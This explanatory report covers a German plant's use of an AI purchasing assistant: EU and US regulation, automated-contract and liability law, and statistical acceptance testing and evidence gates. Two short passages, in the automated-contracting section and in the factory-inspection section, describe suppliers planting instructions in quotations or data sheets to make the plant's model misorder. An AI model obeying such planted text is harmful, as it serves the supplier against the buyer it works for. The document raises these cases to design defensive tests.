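*Conformity* means that the whole system meets all the requirements that apply to it, including those on risk management, data, documentation, logging and oversight. Before supplying the tool, the provider must assess whether it meets them and sign a declaration. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, and only certain biometric systems may need an outside body. The buyer then gets a declaration rather than a certificate, as with the pump's CE marking. The tool's declaration is not evidence that the pump conforms, or vice versa.

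### Duties that remain for the pump assistant

Even when the assistant is not high-risk, the plant must support its staff's *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly. The July amendment softened this duty, so the plant no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and it does not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A sensible training course for buyers might include a few of the assistant's real mistakes on pump requests.

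Transparency duties meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI began to apply on 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission published guidelines on these duties two weeks earlier. If the plant's software negotiates by email with a human salesperson at the pump supplier, the provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. A plant that built the software itself has this duty.

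Data protection law also applies if the assistant processes personal data about suppliers' staff. In Germany, the works council normally has a say in introducing software that can monitor employees, which could include an assistant that logs every buyer's questions.

### Stricter rules for US agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to US federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on acquiring it. M-25-21 classifies AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its list of presumed high-impact purposes includes work with hazardous chemicals. If an agency relied mainly on a model to choose a pump for hydrochloric acid, that use would therefore probably count as high-impact, whereas the German plant's use is outside the EU's high-risk category.

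The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing the system under realistic conditions before use, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training its operators and providing human oversight. An agency without a waiver must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. An agency that cannot inspect the vendor's model can test the system by sending it queries and examining the answers. This is also the most practical method for a private company.

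M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025. It directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training publicly available models on non-public government data without consent. Neither memorandum binds the company's private plant in Houston. Both replaced memoranda from 2024 and can be replaced themselves, so a supplier to an agency should check which version its solicitation cites.

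### A draft ban in medicines production

Medicine makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on how they produce and check medicines. In July 2025, EU regulators published a draft Annex 22 on AI for consultation. The draft excludes language models by name and states that companies should not use them in critical GMP applications. According to PharmTech (2026), it covers only models that are static (their parameters do not change during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). A language model with frozen parameters would be static, and its operator might get it close to deterministic, but the exclusion would still apply.

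The draft annex covers critical uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, according to Scilife, a software vendor. These might well include a model approving a supplier of an active ingredient on its own, but would not include drafting a letter to that supplier. For non-critical work, the draft allows language models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

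GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents objected to a categorical ban on language models and preferred rules based on the risk of the particular use. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* adds that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated the annex as a draft on 19 October. Until a new text takes effect, the 2011 annex on computerised systems continues to apply. For a drug company's buyer, the ban is therefore a proposal and not yet EU law, though it shows how cautious the regulators were in 2025.

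The objection is reasonable, because a ban by type of technology also excludes a language model that performs better than the current process. The regulators' caution is understandable too, because a model that can write any text is much harder to validate than a fixed image classifier that has only two possible outputs, accepting or rejecting a tablet.

### When software places the order

Suppose the plant's purchasing software orders ten pumps instead of one, and nobody checks the order before it goes out. The software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to the contract. Either the plant has to accept the pumps or the supplier has to cancel the order.

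The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one shows where international opinion is heading. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the software's actions. If the parties have agreed how to attribute those actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. For example, if a plant's purchasing system unexpectedly ordered ten pumps, the order would count as the plant's under this default rule.

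Under the model law, a supplier cannot rely on an order placed by a plant's software if the plant could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the plant did not expect it. An order for ten pumps may look normal to a supplier. But if the supplier had planted an instruction in its quotation that made the plant's language model order ten, it could hardly argue that it thought the plant expected the order.

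German courts start from a similar principle without a special law. In 2012, the Federal Court of Justice decided a case in which a customer booking a flight online had entered "still unknown" as the second passenger's name. The airline's system confirmed the booking and the airline collected the fare. The court treated the automated confirmation as the airline's own declaration, but held that the meaning of the customer's entry depended on how a human recipient would understand it, not on how the software processed it. A person would have seen that the second passenger had not been named, and the court found no contract for that seat.

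If German law governs the pump contract, the plant would normally be bound by an order that a human supplier would read as an order for ten. It may be able to cancel if a technical fault changed the quantity between the buyer's entry and the message, though it may then owe the supplier compensation. Cancelling would be much harder if the model had wrongly concluded that the plant needed ten, because a mistaken reason for buying is usually not grounds for undoing a purchase.

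A court may also look at what the programmers knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The platform reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. The majority examined what the programmer who wrote the trading software knew, found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake, and held the platform liable for reversing the trades. That program followed fixed rules. The same test is harder to apply to a purchasing agent that uses a language model, because the model's designer may have had no particular order in mind.

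The plant can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in its framework contract with the supplier that an order above a certain value binds the plant only after a named employee confirms it. The supplier then knows that an order above that value is not final until it is confirmed.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

If the model recommends stainless steel and the acid destroys the pump, the company will probably look first at its contract with the AI vendor. Under standard business terms, the vendor typically provides the service "as is", without promising that the output is accurate, and the customer is responsible for checking it. The terms usually exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost production and cap the vendor's remaining liability, often at the fees for the previous twelve months.

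Suppose the plant pays €24,000 a year for the assistant and loses €600,000 because of the pump. Even if the vendor is at fault and the whole loss counts, the cap limits the claim to 4% of it:

24,000 ÷ 600,000 = 0.04

If the contract excludes lost production, the plant may recover much less. Many AI vendors promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not cover losses from a corroded pump.

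These terms are not always enforceable. German law does not let a company exclude liability for its own intentional wrongdoing in advance, and it restricts standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or personal injury, even between businesses. But the vendor may choose another country's law in the contract. A large buyer can try to negotiate a higher liability cap, advance notice of model changes, and access to logs after an incident. A small buyer will probably have to accept the standard terms and budget for its own checks.

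The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of this in technically complex cases. The manufacturer cannot use its terms to exclude this liability to the injured person.

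The directive helps the plant itself very little, because only natural persons can claim under it, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The plant would have to rely on its contracts and on national law to recover the loss of its ruined pump. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

A technician burned by the acid could have a claim against the pump's manufacturer or, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer. A claim against the AI vendor is less certain. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed dangerous health advice (to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes). The new directive also excludes mere information. A vendor could argue that "use stainless steel" is information like the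 newspaper's advice. The technician could reply that the software produced the advice for this request and was defective. The technician's argument seems stronger for a tool sold specifically for choosing materials, but the courts have not settled the question.

If the technician is the plant's employee, Germany's statutory accident insurance normally compensates the technician in place of the employer. The insurer can recover its costs from an employer that acted with gross negligence. If the buyer ignored a warning from the model, that could then count against the plant, as with the importer's duties.

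| Situation | Duty | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers use the assistant to choose pumps | Support the staff's AI literacy | The plant |
| An AI negotiator writes to a human salesperson | Disclose that it is AI | The provider, or the plant if it built the system |
| A high-risk tool ranks freelancers after 2 December 2027 | Oversee and monitor it, keep logs and inform the freelancers | The plant |
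| The same tool goes on sale after that date | Assess conformity, declare accuracy and make oversight possible | The provider |
| Purchasing software orders ten pumps instead of one | Honour the order, unless the contract or the law of mistake allows otherwise | The plant |
| Bad advice from the model ruins a pump | Bear the loss | Mostly the plant; the vendor up to any enforceable cap |
| A defective pump injures someone | Pay compensation | The pump's manufacturer or importer; accident insurance for employees |

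## Testing the model on the buyer's own cases, before use and after changes

The plant will bear most of the loss if its purchasing assistant recommends the wrong pump, so before buyers rely on the assistant, the plant should find out how often it makes serious mistakes. An *acceptance test* runs the deployed system on the plant's own cases, with a pass mark set in advance. It can cover things that a public benchmark leaves out, such as whether the system finds the current data sheet in the plant's files.

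Buyers do not yet have a finished official method for testing a model on their own cases. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, builds on that draft but does not cover how to build one's own tests.

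Another draft, AI 200-2, is closer to what the plant needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a method for developing customised assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The plant would decide what it needs to know, build a test to find that out, run it, and then ask what the results support.

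Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026 and on AI 200-2 on 6 October. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of either by early December. Its newest evaluation draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), carries the number SP 2400-801, so the final versions may also appear under new numbers. (SI is short for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use as their word for AI.)

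### The decision and its errors

The plant could define the decision as reading an offer for a pump and its documents, then approving the offer for ordering, rejecting it or sending it to an engineer. "Help with purchasing" is too vague to test. The plant can then list the ways this decision can go wrong and set a limit for each. The limits below are invented.

| Error | Likely harm | Highest acceptable rate |
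|---|---|---:|
| Approves an ordinary motor for a room with solvent vapour | Explosion | 1% |
| Approves a supplier under sanctions | Penalties, blocked payment | 1% |
| Rejects a suitable pump | Delay, higher price | 10% |
| Sends an easy case to an engineer | Wasted time | 30% |

The last two rows matter because a system that rejects every offer never approves a dangerous one. A limit of 1% for the wrong motor would be far too high if the system ordered pumps by itself, and is tolerable only if a later check catches nearly all of the remaining errors. According to Princeton University, an agent with 90% accuracy may similarly be suitable for helping a person but inadequate for working alone.

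### Choosing the cases and fixing the answers

The best source of cases is the plant's own archive. Someone who does not work on the assistant should draw past requests at random, separately for each category of purchase and each jurisdiction. The draw should include offers that the plant refused, because completed orders contain few bad pumps. The assistant should receive only the information the buyer had on the day of the decision. An engineer's later note rejecting the motor, for example, would make the test too easy by revealing the answer.

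It helps to define the categories before sorting the requests. For *IndustryBench*, three models assigned each question to one of seven capabilities, and all three agreed on only 64.5% of the questions. A request for a pump in a solvent room could go under materials, explosion protection or both. If a plant sorts such cases after seeing the results, it can assign the failures to the categories where they matter least.

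Two experts then write the correct answer to each case without seeing the system's output, and a third settles disagreements. The plant's original decision is a poor answer key because the engineer may have been wrong or the law may have changed. The right answer to an incomplete request may be a question, such as which explosion zone the room is in. The experts should also list acceptable alternative wordings. In *IndustryBench*, many of the cases where the automated judge and the human expert differed by two points or more involved near-synonyms such as "fault signal contact" and "alarm switch".

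Errors in the answer key can distort test scores. Princeton University researchers report that almost every agent's predictability score improved after they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark. The faulty key had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

The assistant's developers must not see the test cases. This includes the vendor and any plant staff who write the assistant's instructions. The plant can give them a separate set of cases to work with, but it should keep the test cases secure and get the vendor's written agreement not to train on anything that passes through its service during the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that also tests models on hidden questions, though NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks.

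After a failed test, the developers will reasonably ask to see the failures. Once the developers have seen them, those cases belong to the development set, so the plant needs new ones for the next test.

### Running the whole system

The test should use the same model version, instructions, document store and software checks that buyers will use, and the documents should be entered as they arrived, including crooked scans. The plant should record the answer both before and after human review, because a careful reviewer's corrections can hide a weak model's errors until that reviewer is absent.

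It is also better to grade the outcome than the explanation, because a model can describe the right motor in its answer and still put the wrong one in the order. For the pump, the outcome is the order in the purchasing software, with its exact type number and quantity. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), the president of Alibaba.com compares testing an agent only on what it says to grading pilots on a written exam. His company, which sells such an agent, built a test with 107 complete commerce tasks, some of them in procurement.

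If another model grades the answers, experts should check its grades on a sample of the plant's own cases. A model that grades short technical answers well may do badly on forty-page certificates.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the system makes a serious error in a share p of all cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

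(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases, the true error rate could therefore still be about 3%. The plant needs 299 clean cases to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The expert time needed grows in proportion to the number of cases. If two experts each spend 20 minutes on a case, 299 cases take about 200 hours and 2,995 take about 2,000, which is more than a working year for one person. Few plants will be able to show an error rate below 0.1% this way, so plants also need other controls for errors that must be that rare.

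A zero-failure test is also hard on good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, well below the 1% limit, would still have at least one failure in 299 cases about 45% of the time. The plant can allow a few failures if it tests more cases:

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
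| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The plant has to choose a row before it starts. If it runs 299 cases, finds one failure and then decides to continue to 473, a system with a true error rate of 1% gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more. Rerunning the test after every small change to the instructions also raises it, even if nobody intends to cheat.

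The same mathematics applies to a checker. The automated safety judge in IndustryBench found all 24 of the violations that an expert had found. With a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail, the lower limit for its true detection rate is:

0.025^(1/24) ≈ 0.86

The judge could therefore be missing up to about 14% of violations. The trial used 200 answers, but only the 24 with a violation can be used to estimate how many the judge misses. Similarly, if a plant tests its sanctions screening on 1,000 suppliers and five are on a sanctions list, it has only five cases for measuring the most serious error, which is missing a listed supplier.

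All of these numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble future purchases. If the archive contains the same monthly order for seals 40 times, those orders are closer to one case than to 40. A buyer can remove near-duplicates, as IndustryBench did, or keep one order per product.

A small plant may not have 299 suitable purchases in its archive. It could borrow cases from sister plants in the same jurisdiction. It could also accept a weaker result and use the assistant only where an engineer checks every answer anyway. Sixty cases without an error still show an error rate below about 5%.

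### A good average with a failing category

Suppose the plant tests 400 cases in four categories:

| Category | Cases | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Materials | 150 | 148 | 98.7% |
| Data sheets | 130 | 129 | 99.2% |
| Supplier documents | 100 | 99 | 99.0% |
| Explosion protection | 20 | 12 | 60.0% |
| All cases | 400 | 388 | 97.0% |

A manager who sees only the 97% will probably approve the system, although it gets two in five explosion-protection cases wrong. An IndustryBench average can hide failures in the same way, because some of its categories are very small.

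The remedy is a pass mark for each category, but a small category gives only an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If the system had answered all 20 explosion-protection questions correctly, its true error rate there could still be almost 14%. Requiring 299 error-free cases in every category is rarely possible, because four categories in three jurisdictions would take 3,588 cases. The plant should use its experts' time on the categories where an error could injure someone or break the law, and accept wider limits on the error rate for the others.

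### Random cases and targeted cases

Even a large random sample can miss a rare danger. Suppose one request in 200 is for a motor in a room with solvent vapour, the request doesn't mention the vapour, and the system always chooses the wrong motor. A random test of 299 cases has a 22% chance of containing no such request. If it contains none and the system makes no other errors, the system passes. The conclusion that its error rate is below 1% would be correct, because the rate is 0.5%, but the plant would still get the wrong motor every time this hazard occurs.

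The plant therefore needs a second set of cases, built around the errors it wants to catch. It can start with the common failures in industrial purchasing that *IndustryLLM* lists: citing a superseded edition of a standard, converting units wrongly, combining flanges with incompatible ratings, assuming a load without evidence, and treating a requirement as met because the catalogue does not mention it. The plant can take a real request and change one fact, for example by replacing the motor's certificate with the one for the next product in the catalogue. It should also keep the unchanged request as a case, so that a system cannot pass by rejecting everything.

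If the system handles 60 targeted vapour cases without an error, its failure rate on such cases is probably below 5%. At one such request in 200, that would mean at most about one wrong motor in 4,000 purchases:

0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025

This estimate could be wrong because the plant may not know how often the hazard occurs, and the cases it invents may be easier than the ones that happen. The plant should also keep the targeted results out of the overall average, since including 60 deliberately difficult cases would distort the everyday error rate. Random cases alone, however, provide little information about the rare hazard.

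### What repeated runs reveal

The plant should run each case several times to separate errors that always recur from errors that come and go. Suppose two systems each answer 100 cases five times:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases wrong in all five runs | 10 | 0 |
| Cases wrong in one run out of five | 0 | 50 |
| Correct answers out of 500 | 450 | 450 |

Both systems are right 90% of the time, and a single run would probably not distinguish them. But the ten cases that System A gets wrong may have something in common, such as scanned drawings, and the plant can then handle those requests without it. System B's errors are not concentrated in one kind of request, so the plant cannot avoid them this way.

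For System B, the plant could run every request twice and send it to an engineer if the answers differ. If each of the 50 unstable cases fails one time in five, independently on each run, both answers will be wrong in about two cases (4%). The answers will differ in about 16 others, which the engineer would have to check. Running requests twice doesn't help with System A, which gives the same wrong answer both times.

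Repeated runs do not replace additional cases. With 60 cases and five runs, the plant has 300 answers, but for a system like A these contain no more information than 60. A common formula for the equivalent number of independent answers is:

nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here, n is the number of cases, m the number of runs per case and r the correlation between runs of the same case. If r is 0.5, the 300 answers give as much information as 100 independent ones. The plant does not know r beforehand, so it is safer to count cases instead of answers and to treat a case as failed if any of its runs contains a serious error.

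### What factory inspection can and cannot teach

Industrial buyers already use *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector checks some items from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if the number of defects is small enough. One common plan in the international standard ISO 2859-1 takes 80 bolts from a delivery of 1,000 and accepts it if at most two are defective. The plan's nominal quality level is 1%, and it accepts about 95% of deliveries in which 1% of the bolts are defective. But it also accepts about 23% of deliveries in which 5% are defective. Passing at the 1% level therefore does not show that at most 1% of the bolts are defective, and the same caution applies to a model's pass mark.

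*First-article inspection* is a closer match for the initial test. Before a supplier starts series production, the buyer checks one of the first parts against every requirement on the drawing. In aerospace, the supplier has to repeat all or part of the inspection after a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the place of production. The buyer of a language model can likewise repeat all or part of the initial test for a new model version.

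The comparison with bolt inspection is imperfect because inspectors sample at random from an existing delivery, whereas the plant tests a model on old requests to learn about future ones. A model's errors also come in groups. If it misreads one of a manufacturer's certificates, it will probably misread the others, so 50 orders can go wrong for the same reason within a week. Defective bolts can also share a cause, such as a worn tool, but factories know many of these causes and watch for them.

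Suppliers can also adapt to a model. A salesperson who learns that the buyer's software favours certain phrases will put them in every offer, and a dishonest one may hide an instruction to the model in a data sheet. The error rate for that supplier could then jump from almost zero to 100% without any change at the plant, and no sample of past purchases can predict this. The targeted cases should therefore include some manipulated documents, and the plant needs to keep testing after the system goes into use.

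### Which changes call for a new test

A test result applies to the system that the plant tested. Some changes affect everything the system does, while others affect only a few kinds of request:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model version | The complete test, with some new cases |
| Someone edits the instructions | All targeted cases and a random sample from every category |
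| New or reorganised documents in the store | Cases that need those documents, and a few that should not use them |
| A new edition of a standard, or a new law | Cases that depend on it, after experts have corrected the answers |
| Purchases for a new country | A new set of cases with answers from a local expert |

A new edition of a standard is the easiest change to mishandle, because the plant's answer key can go out of date, just as a benchmark's can. When the EU's machinery law changes on 20 January 2027, some correct answers will become wrong, so the plant should prepare answers for both the old and new law now.

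When a new model version arrives, the plant should compare it with the old one case by case. In the 400-case example, suppose the new version corrects nine of the old errors but makes three new ones. Accuracy rises from 97.0% to 98.5%. If the three new errors are approvals of unprotected motors that the old version rejected, the plant should keep the old version, even though the new one is more accurate overall.

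Vendors do not always announce changes to their models, so the contract should require notice and, if possible, let the plant stay on a fixed version for some months. As an inexpensive extra check, the plant can run the same 30 cases every week and investigate if the answers suddenly differ from the usual pattern. Staff will gradually become familiar with these cases, so the acceptance test needs different ones.

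Test cases also become outdated. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the developers of AI safety benchmarks, calls for shared standards on when to update or retire a benchmark. The signs it suggests watching for include saturation, where the test no longer separates good systems from better ones, and a growing difference between the test questions and real inputs. The study also found that companies often update their internal safety tests with material from user logs. A plant can do the same by adding requests that surprised its engineers during the year.

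### Logs, live samples and a stop rule

To investigate a wrong order, the plant must be able to reconstruct what the system saw. For each decision, the log should contain:

- the original request and the exact documents that the system retrieved
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the document store
- every search and software check, with its result
- the system's answer, the reviewer's decision and any reason for changing the answer
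- what staff found when the goods arrived

The official guidance on this is still unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work. In the meantime, buyers could borrow a method from *ADMITBench* (2026), a test framework for industrial advice from language models. It turns each proposed action into a record and checks the record's integrity, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority and procedure, and the predicted physical consequences. Each check is tied to a particular version of the safety case (the documented argument that an operation is safe), so someone can repeat it later and get the same verdict, which is not possible with a purchasing log that stores only "approved".

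Detailed logs can also show errors that final results and accuracy scores do not. When researchers at Princeton examined complete records of customer service tasks, the most common violation they found was a wrong charge or refund.

The plant then needs to check some live decisions for errors that nobody has reported. Suppose the company uses the assistant for 2,000 decisions a month. An engineer could repeat 100 of them, chosen at random from both approvals and rejections, without seeing the system's answer. Checking only the cases that the system marks as doubtful would miss errors in the cases it does not mark. If the sample consists of finished decisions, it estimates the *residual error rate*, the share of decisions that are still wrong after every check. If three months of checks find no severe error, the 300 cases are enough to put the rate of such errors below 1%, provided the system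 has not changed in that time.

A *stop rule* says in advance which results will make the plant switch the system off. The rule needs numbers, because a manager who has just saved €50,000 with the assistant may find reasons to wait for more data. For this company, it might read:

The buyer should stop using the system for a category of purchases after one confirmed severe error in that category, and for all purchases if six or more of the 100 decisions sampled in a month contain any error.

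If the company accepts an ordinary error rate of 2%, a system at that rate would reach six errors in only about 1.5% of months. If the rate rose to 8%, the rule would stop the system within a month about 82% of the time. However, the rule reacts slowly to smaller changes. A rise from 2% to 4% would trigger it in only about one month in five, and there would be about an even chance that the system was still running after three months. A larger sample or a lower limit would help, but a larger sample would require more work and a lower limit would cause more false alarms.

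The rule for severe errors is deliberately strict because model errors often recur, so the first wrong motor may be one of several. Even with a true rate of one severe error in 1,000, the monthly sample alone would stop a category about once a year on average if all the purchases were in that category. After a severe error, the staff should search the log for other decisions with the same cause and hold any open orders they find.

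While the system is off, buyers have to do the work themselves, which is possible only if the company has kept enough staff and they have stayed in practice. The company can restart the system once it has corrected the cause and the system has passed a test on new cases. The cases need to be new because the developers have already seen the answer to the one that triggered the stop.

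## Requiring evidence before a product or supplier is accepted

An acceptance test measures how often the plant's assistant makes a serious mistake, but an assistant that passes will still sometimes recommend an ordinary motor for the pump room. To stop such orders, the plant needs an *evidence gate*, a rule that blocks a product or supplier until current documents show that it meets every binding requirement.

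### The three-way rule

*IndustryLLM*, the report on Alibaba's purchasing model, describes such a gate in detail. The model first sorts the buyer's request into binding requirements, preferences and open questions. For the pump, a motor suitable for Zone 1 is a binding requirement, and a low price is a preference. The temperature of the acid is an open question if the request leaves it out.

Each binding requirement becomes a short record with a property, a comparison, a value and a unit, such as "temperature limit, at least, 50, °C". The record also shows whether it requires or excludes something ("no cast iron"), and whether the buyer stated the requirement or the model inferred it. The system must keep the evidence for each inferred requirement, such as a fluoropolymer pump lining inferred from the word "acid".

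The system then compares each requirement with the documents about the product. A document is valid only if it comes from an accepted kind of source, covers this product and is recent enough. There are three possible results:

violated = a valid document contradicts the requirement

satisfied = a valid document supports the requirement, and none contradicts it

unknown = any other case

A product is eligible only if it satisfies every binding requirement and no critical question is open. The system marks a requirement "unknown" if a document is missing, a certificate has expired or a supplier's claim is unverified, and "unknown" never counts as satisfied. If two documents conflict, the system uses the one from the higher-ranking source, for example a certificate over a catalogue page. If the ranking does not resolve the conflict, the system marks the requirement "unknown".

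It helps to record the reason for each unknown, because a buyer has to request a missing document but investigate a contradiction. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) presents a scheme for checking designs against technical standards that uses four values instead of three for a similar reason.

Under the three-way rule, preferences matter only after eligibility has been decided. A cheap pump that meets nine of ten requirements is excluded, even though it might appear at the top of an ordinary catalogue search.

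*IndustryLLM* proposes the rule as a design for the system around the model but does not test it end to end. Its benchmark scores and marketplace trials measure other things. The case for the rule is mostly logical, since a missing certificate is no reason to think a motor is safe. Evidence on how well such rules work has to come from similar systems, mostly in other fields.

The gate also checks only the requirements on its list. If nobody mentions the solvent vapour, an ordinary motor can pass. *IndustryLLM* reduces this risk by requiring a set of critical facts for each product category before the system can approve anything. Its example for pumps includes the liquid, its temperature and viscosity, and the required flow and pressure. The German plant would have to add the explosion zone to that list.

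### The pump's file two weeks before the review

The reviewer at the German plant signed the statement about the HX-40 pump on 4 December 2026. Two weeks earlier, the file might have looked like this:

| Requirement | Document needed | Date and scope of the document | Result | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lining resists the acid at 50 °C | Manufacturer's resistance data | March 2026; covers this lining, but only at 20 °C | Unknown | Ask for data at 50 °C |
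| The motor is suitable for Zone 1 | EU type-examination certificate | Still valid; names motor M-80, but the offer lists M-90 | Unknown | Ask for the M-90 certificate |
| The flange fits the plant's DN 50 pipe | Dimensional drawing | Current revision for the HX-40; shows DN 40 | Violated | Ask for a DN 50 version |
| The supplier, its owners and its bank are not under EU or US sanctions | Sanctions lists and a company register extract | Both from the same day; cover all three | Satisfied | Repeat before ordering and before payment |
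| The pump conforms to EU machinery law | Declaration under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | The manufacturer has not issued it yet | Unknown | Put it in the contract and block installation until it arrives |

This offer satisfies only one of the five requirements, but a keyword search would probably rate it highly because it is for an acid pump with a fluoropolymer lining and an explosion-protection certificate. The certificate is for the M-80, so it is not evidence for or against the M-90.

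The plant needs one gate for ordering and another for installation, each with its own list of documents. The manufacturer normally issues the declaration in the last row only when the pump is finished, so requiring it before the order would block every new pump.

### A bolt with two lengths

A buyer's request can also contain conflicting information. In the bolt request from *IndustryLLM*, the buyer gave two lengths, 35 mm and 50 mm. A system that picks one has an even chance of ordering bolts that do not fit. Under the three-way rule, the system treats the length as unknown and asks the buyer which one is right before it searches the catalogue.

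The same request is ambiguous in a less obvious way, because the standard it refers to, GB/T 16674 for hexagon bolts with a flange, has several parts. Code of China, a seller of translated standards, lists GB/T 16674.1-2016, and *GB/T 16674.3-2023 English PDF*, another seller's page, lists a newer part for bolts with a different grade of head. A careful system would also ask which part the buyer means.

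### Dividing the work

A short program can reliably do checks that have one right answer, such as converting units, comparing a value with a threshold, checking an expiry date, searching a list and enforcing a spending limit. A language model is more useful for finding the value to be checked in a forty-page document. People have to decide what the law requires and whether the evidence is credible.

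| Check | Ordinary software | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid temperature | Converts 122 °F to 50 °C and compares it with the limit | Finds the limit in the data sheet | Decides what to do if the data sheet gives no limit |
| Motor certificate | Compares the type number and expiry date | Reads both from a scan | Confirms the certificate with the body that issued it |
| Sanctions | Searches the current lists | Suggests matches with other spellings | Decides whether two names belong to the same company |
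| Order | Blocks orders above the spending limit | Summarises the differences between offers | Approves the purchase |

The software part can be simple. In *AspisAI* (2026), a system for checking compliance with several standards, each condition has a field, a comparison and an expected value. A condition passes only if the field is filled in and the comparison holds, and the same inputs always give the same decision. For the motor, the condition could be that the certificate's expiry date is later than the delivery date.

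In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of dividing bill checks between software and a language model. The software finds the fee catalogue that was valid on the treatment date, then checks maximum quantities and forbidden combinations. The language model judges only whether the medical notes support each item on the bill, and it must quote the notes word for word. If the quotation is not in the notes, the software discards the judgment.

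The team ran four models on 36 invented cases, and also gave each model the whole task to do alone:

| Model | Correct results, alone | Correct results, with software | Wrong approvals, alone | Wrong approvals, with software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gemma4:31b | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| qwen3:14b | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| qwen3:4b | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

The division helped the weakest model most, cutting its wrong approvals from 14 to 5, but the model that did best alone got seven fewer cases right with it. These were small models that ran once on a catalogue of only 14 codes, so the results are weak evidence for a buyer with hundreds of rules and a stronger model.

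One case shows the advantage of letting software calculate the final result. Working alone on a bill with a code that was not in the catalogue, qwen3:14b found that no rule applied to the code but still approved the bill. The software cannot make this mistake, because it approves a bill only if every item has passed.

### Legal rules as program code

*Beyond Checklists* (Bernabei, Bramante et al., 2026) applies the same idea to product law. It describes a system that checks products against cybersecurity requirements in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A legal expert and a programmer first translate the law into Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. Catala rules, like many laws, consist of a general case and its exceptions. If two exceptions apply and neither has been assigned priority, the program stops with an error instead of applying one of them.

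A language model reads the manufacturer's documents and answers true-or-false questions, giving a confidence value and a short justification for each. The Catala program then uses the answers to work out whether the product complies. An inspector who disagrees with the result can see whether the model misread a document or the program contains a wrong rule.

The team tried the system on one simulated product, a household gas detector with Wi-Fi. They reported no accuracy figures, so the trial shows that the parts can work together but not how often the answers are right. Someone also has to write and maintain code for each law, which for the pump would mean at least the laws on machinery, explosion protection and sanctions.

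The model is instructed to answer "false" when information is missing. This is cautious for a question such as whether a product encrypts its data, because "false" counts against approval. But if the plant used the same instruction when asking whether flammable vapour can collect in the pump room, and the file did not mention vapour, the model would answer "false" and the program would accept an ordinary motor. The three-way rule avoids this because the model would answer "unknown".

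### Finding the requirements in a standard

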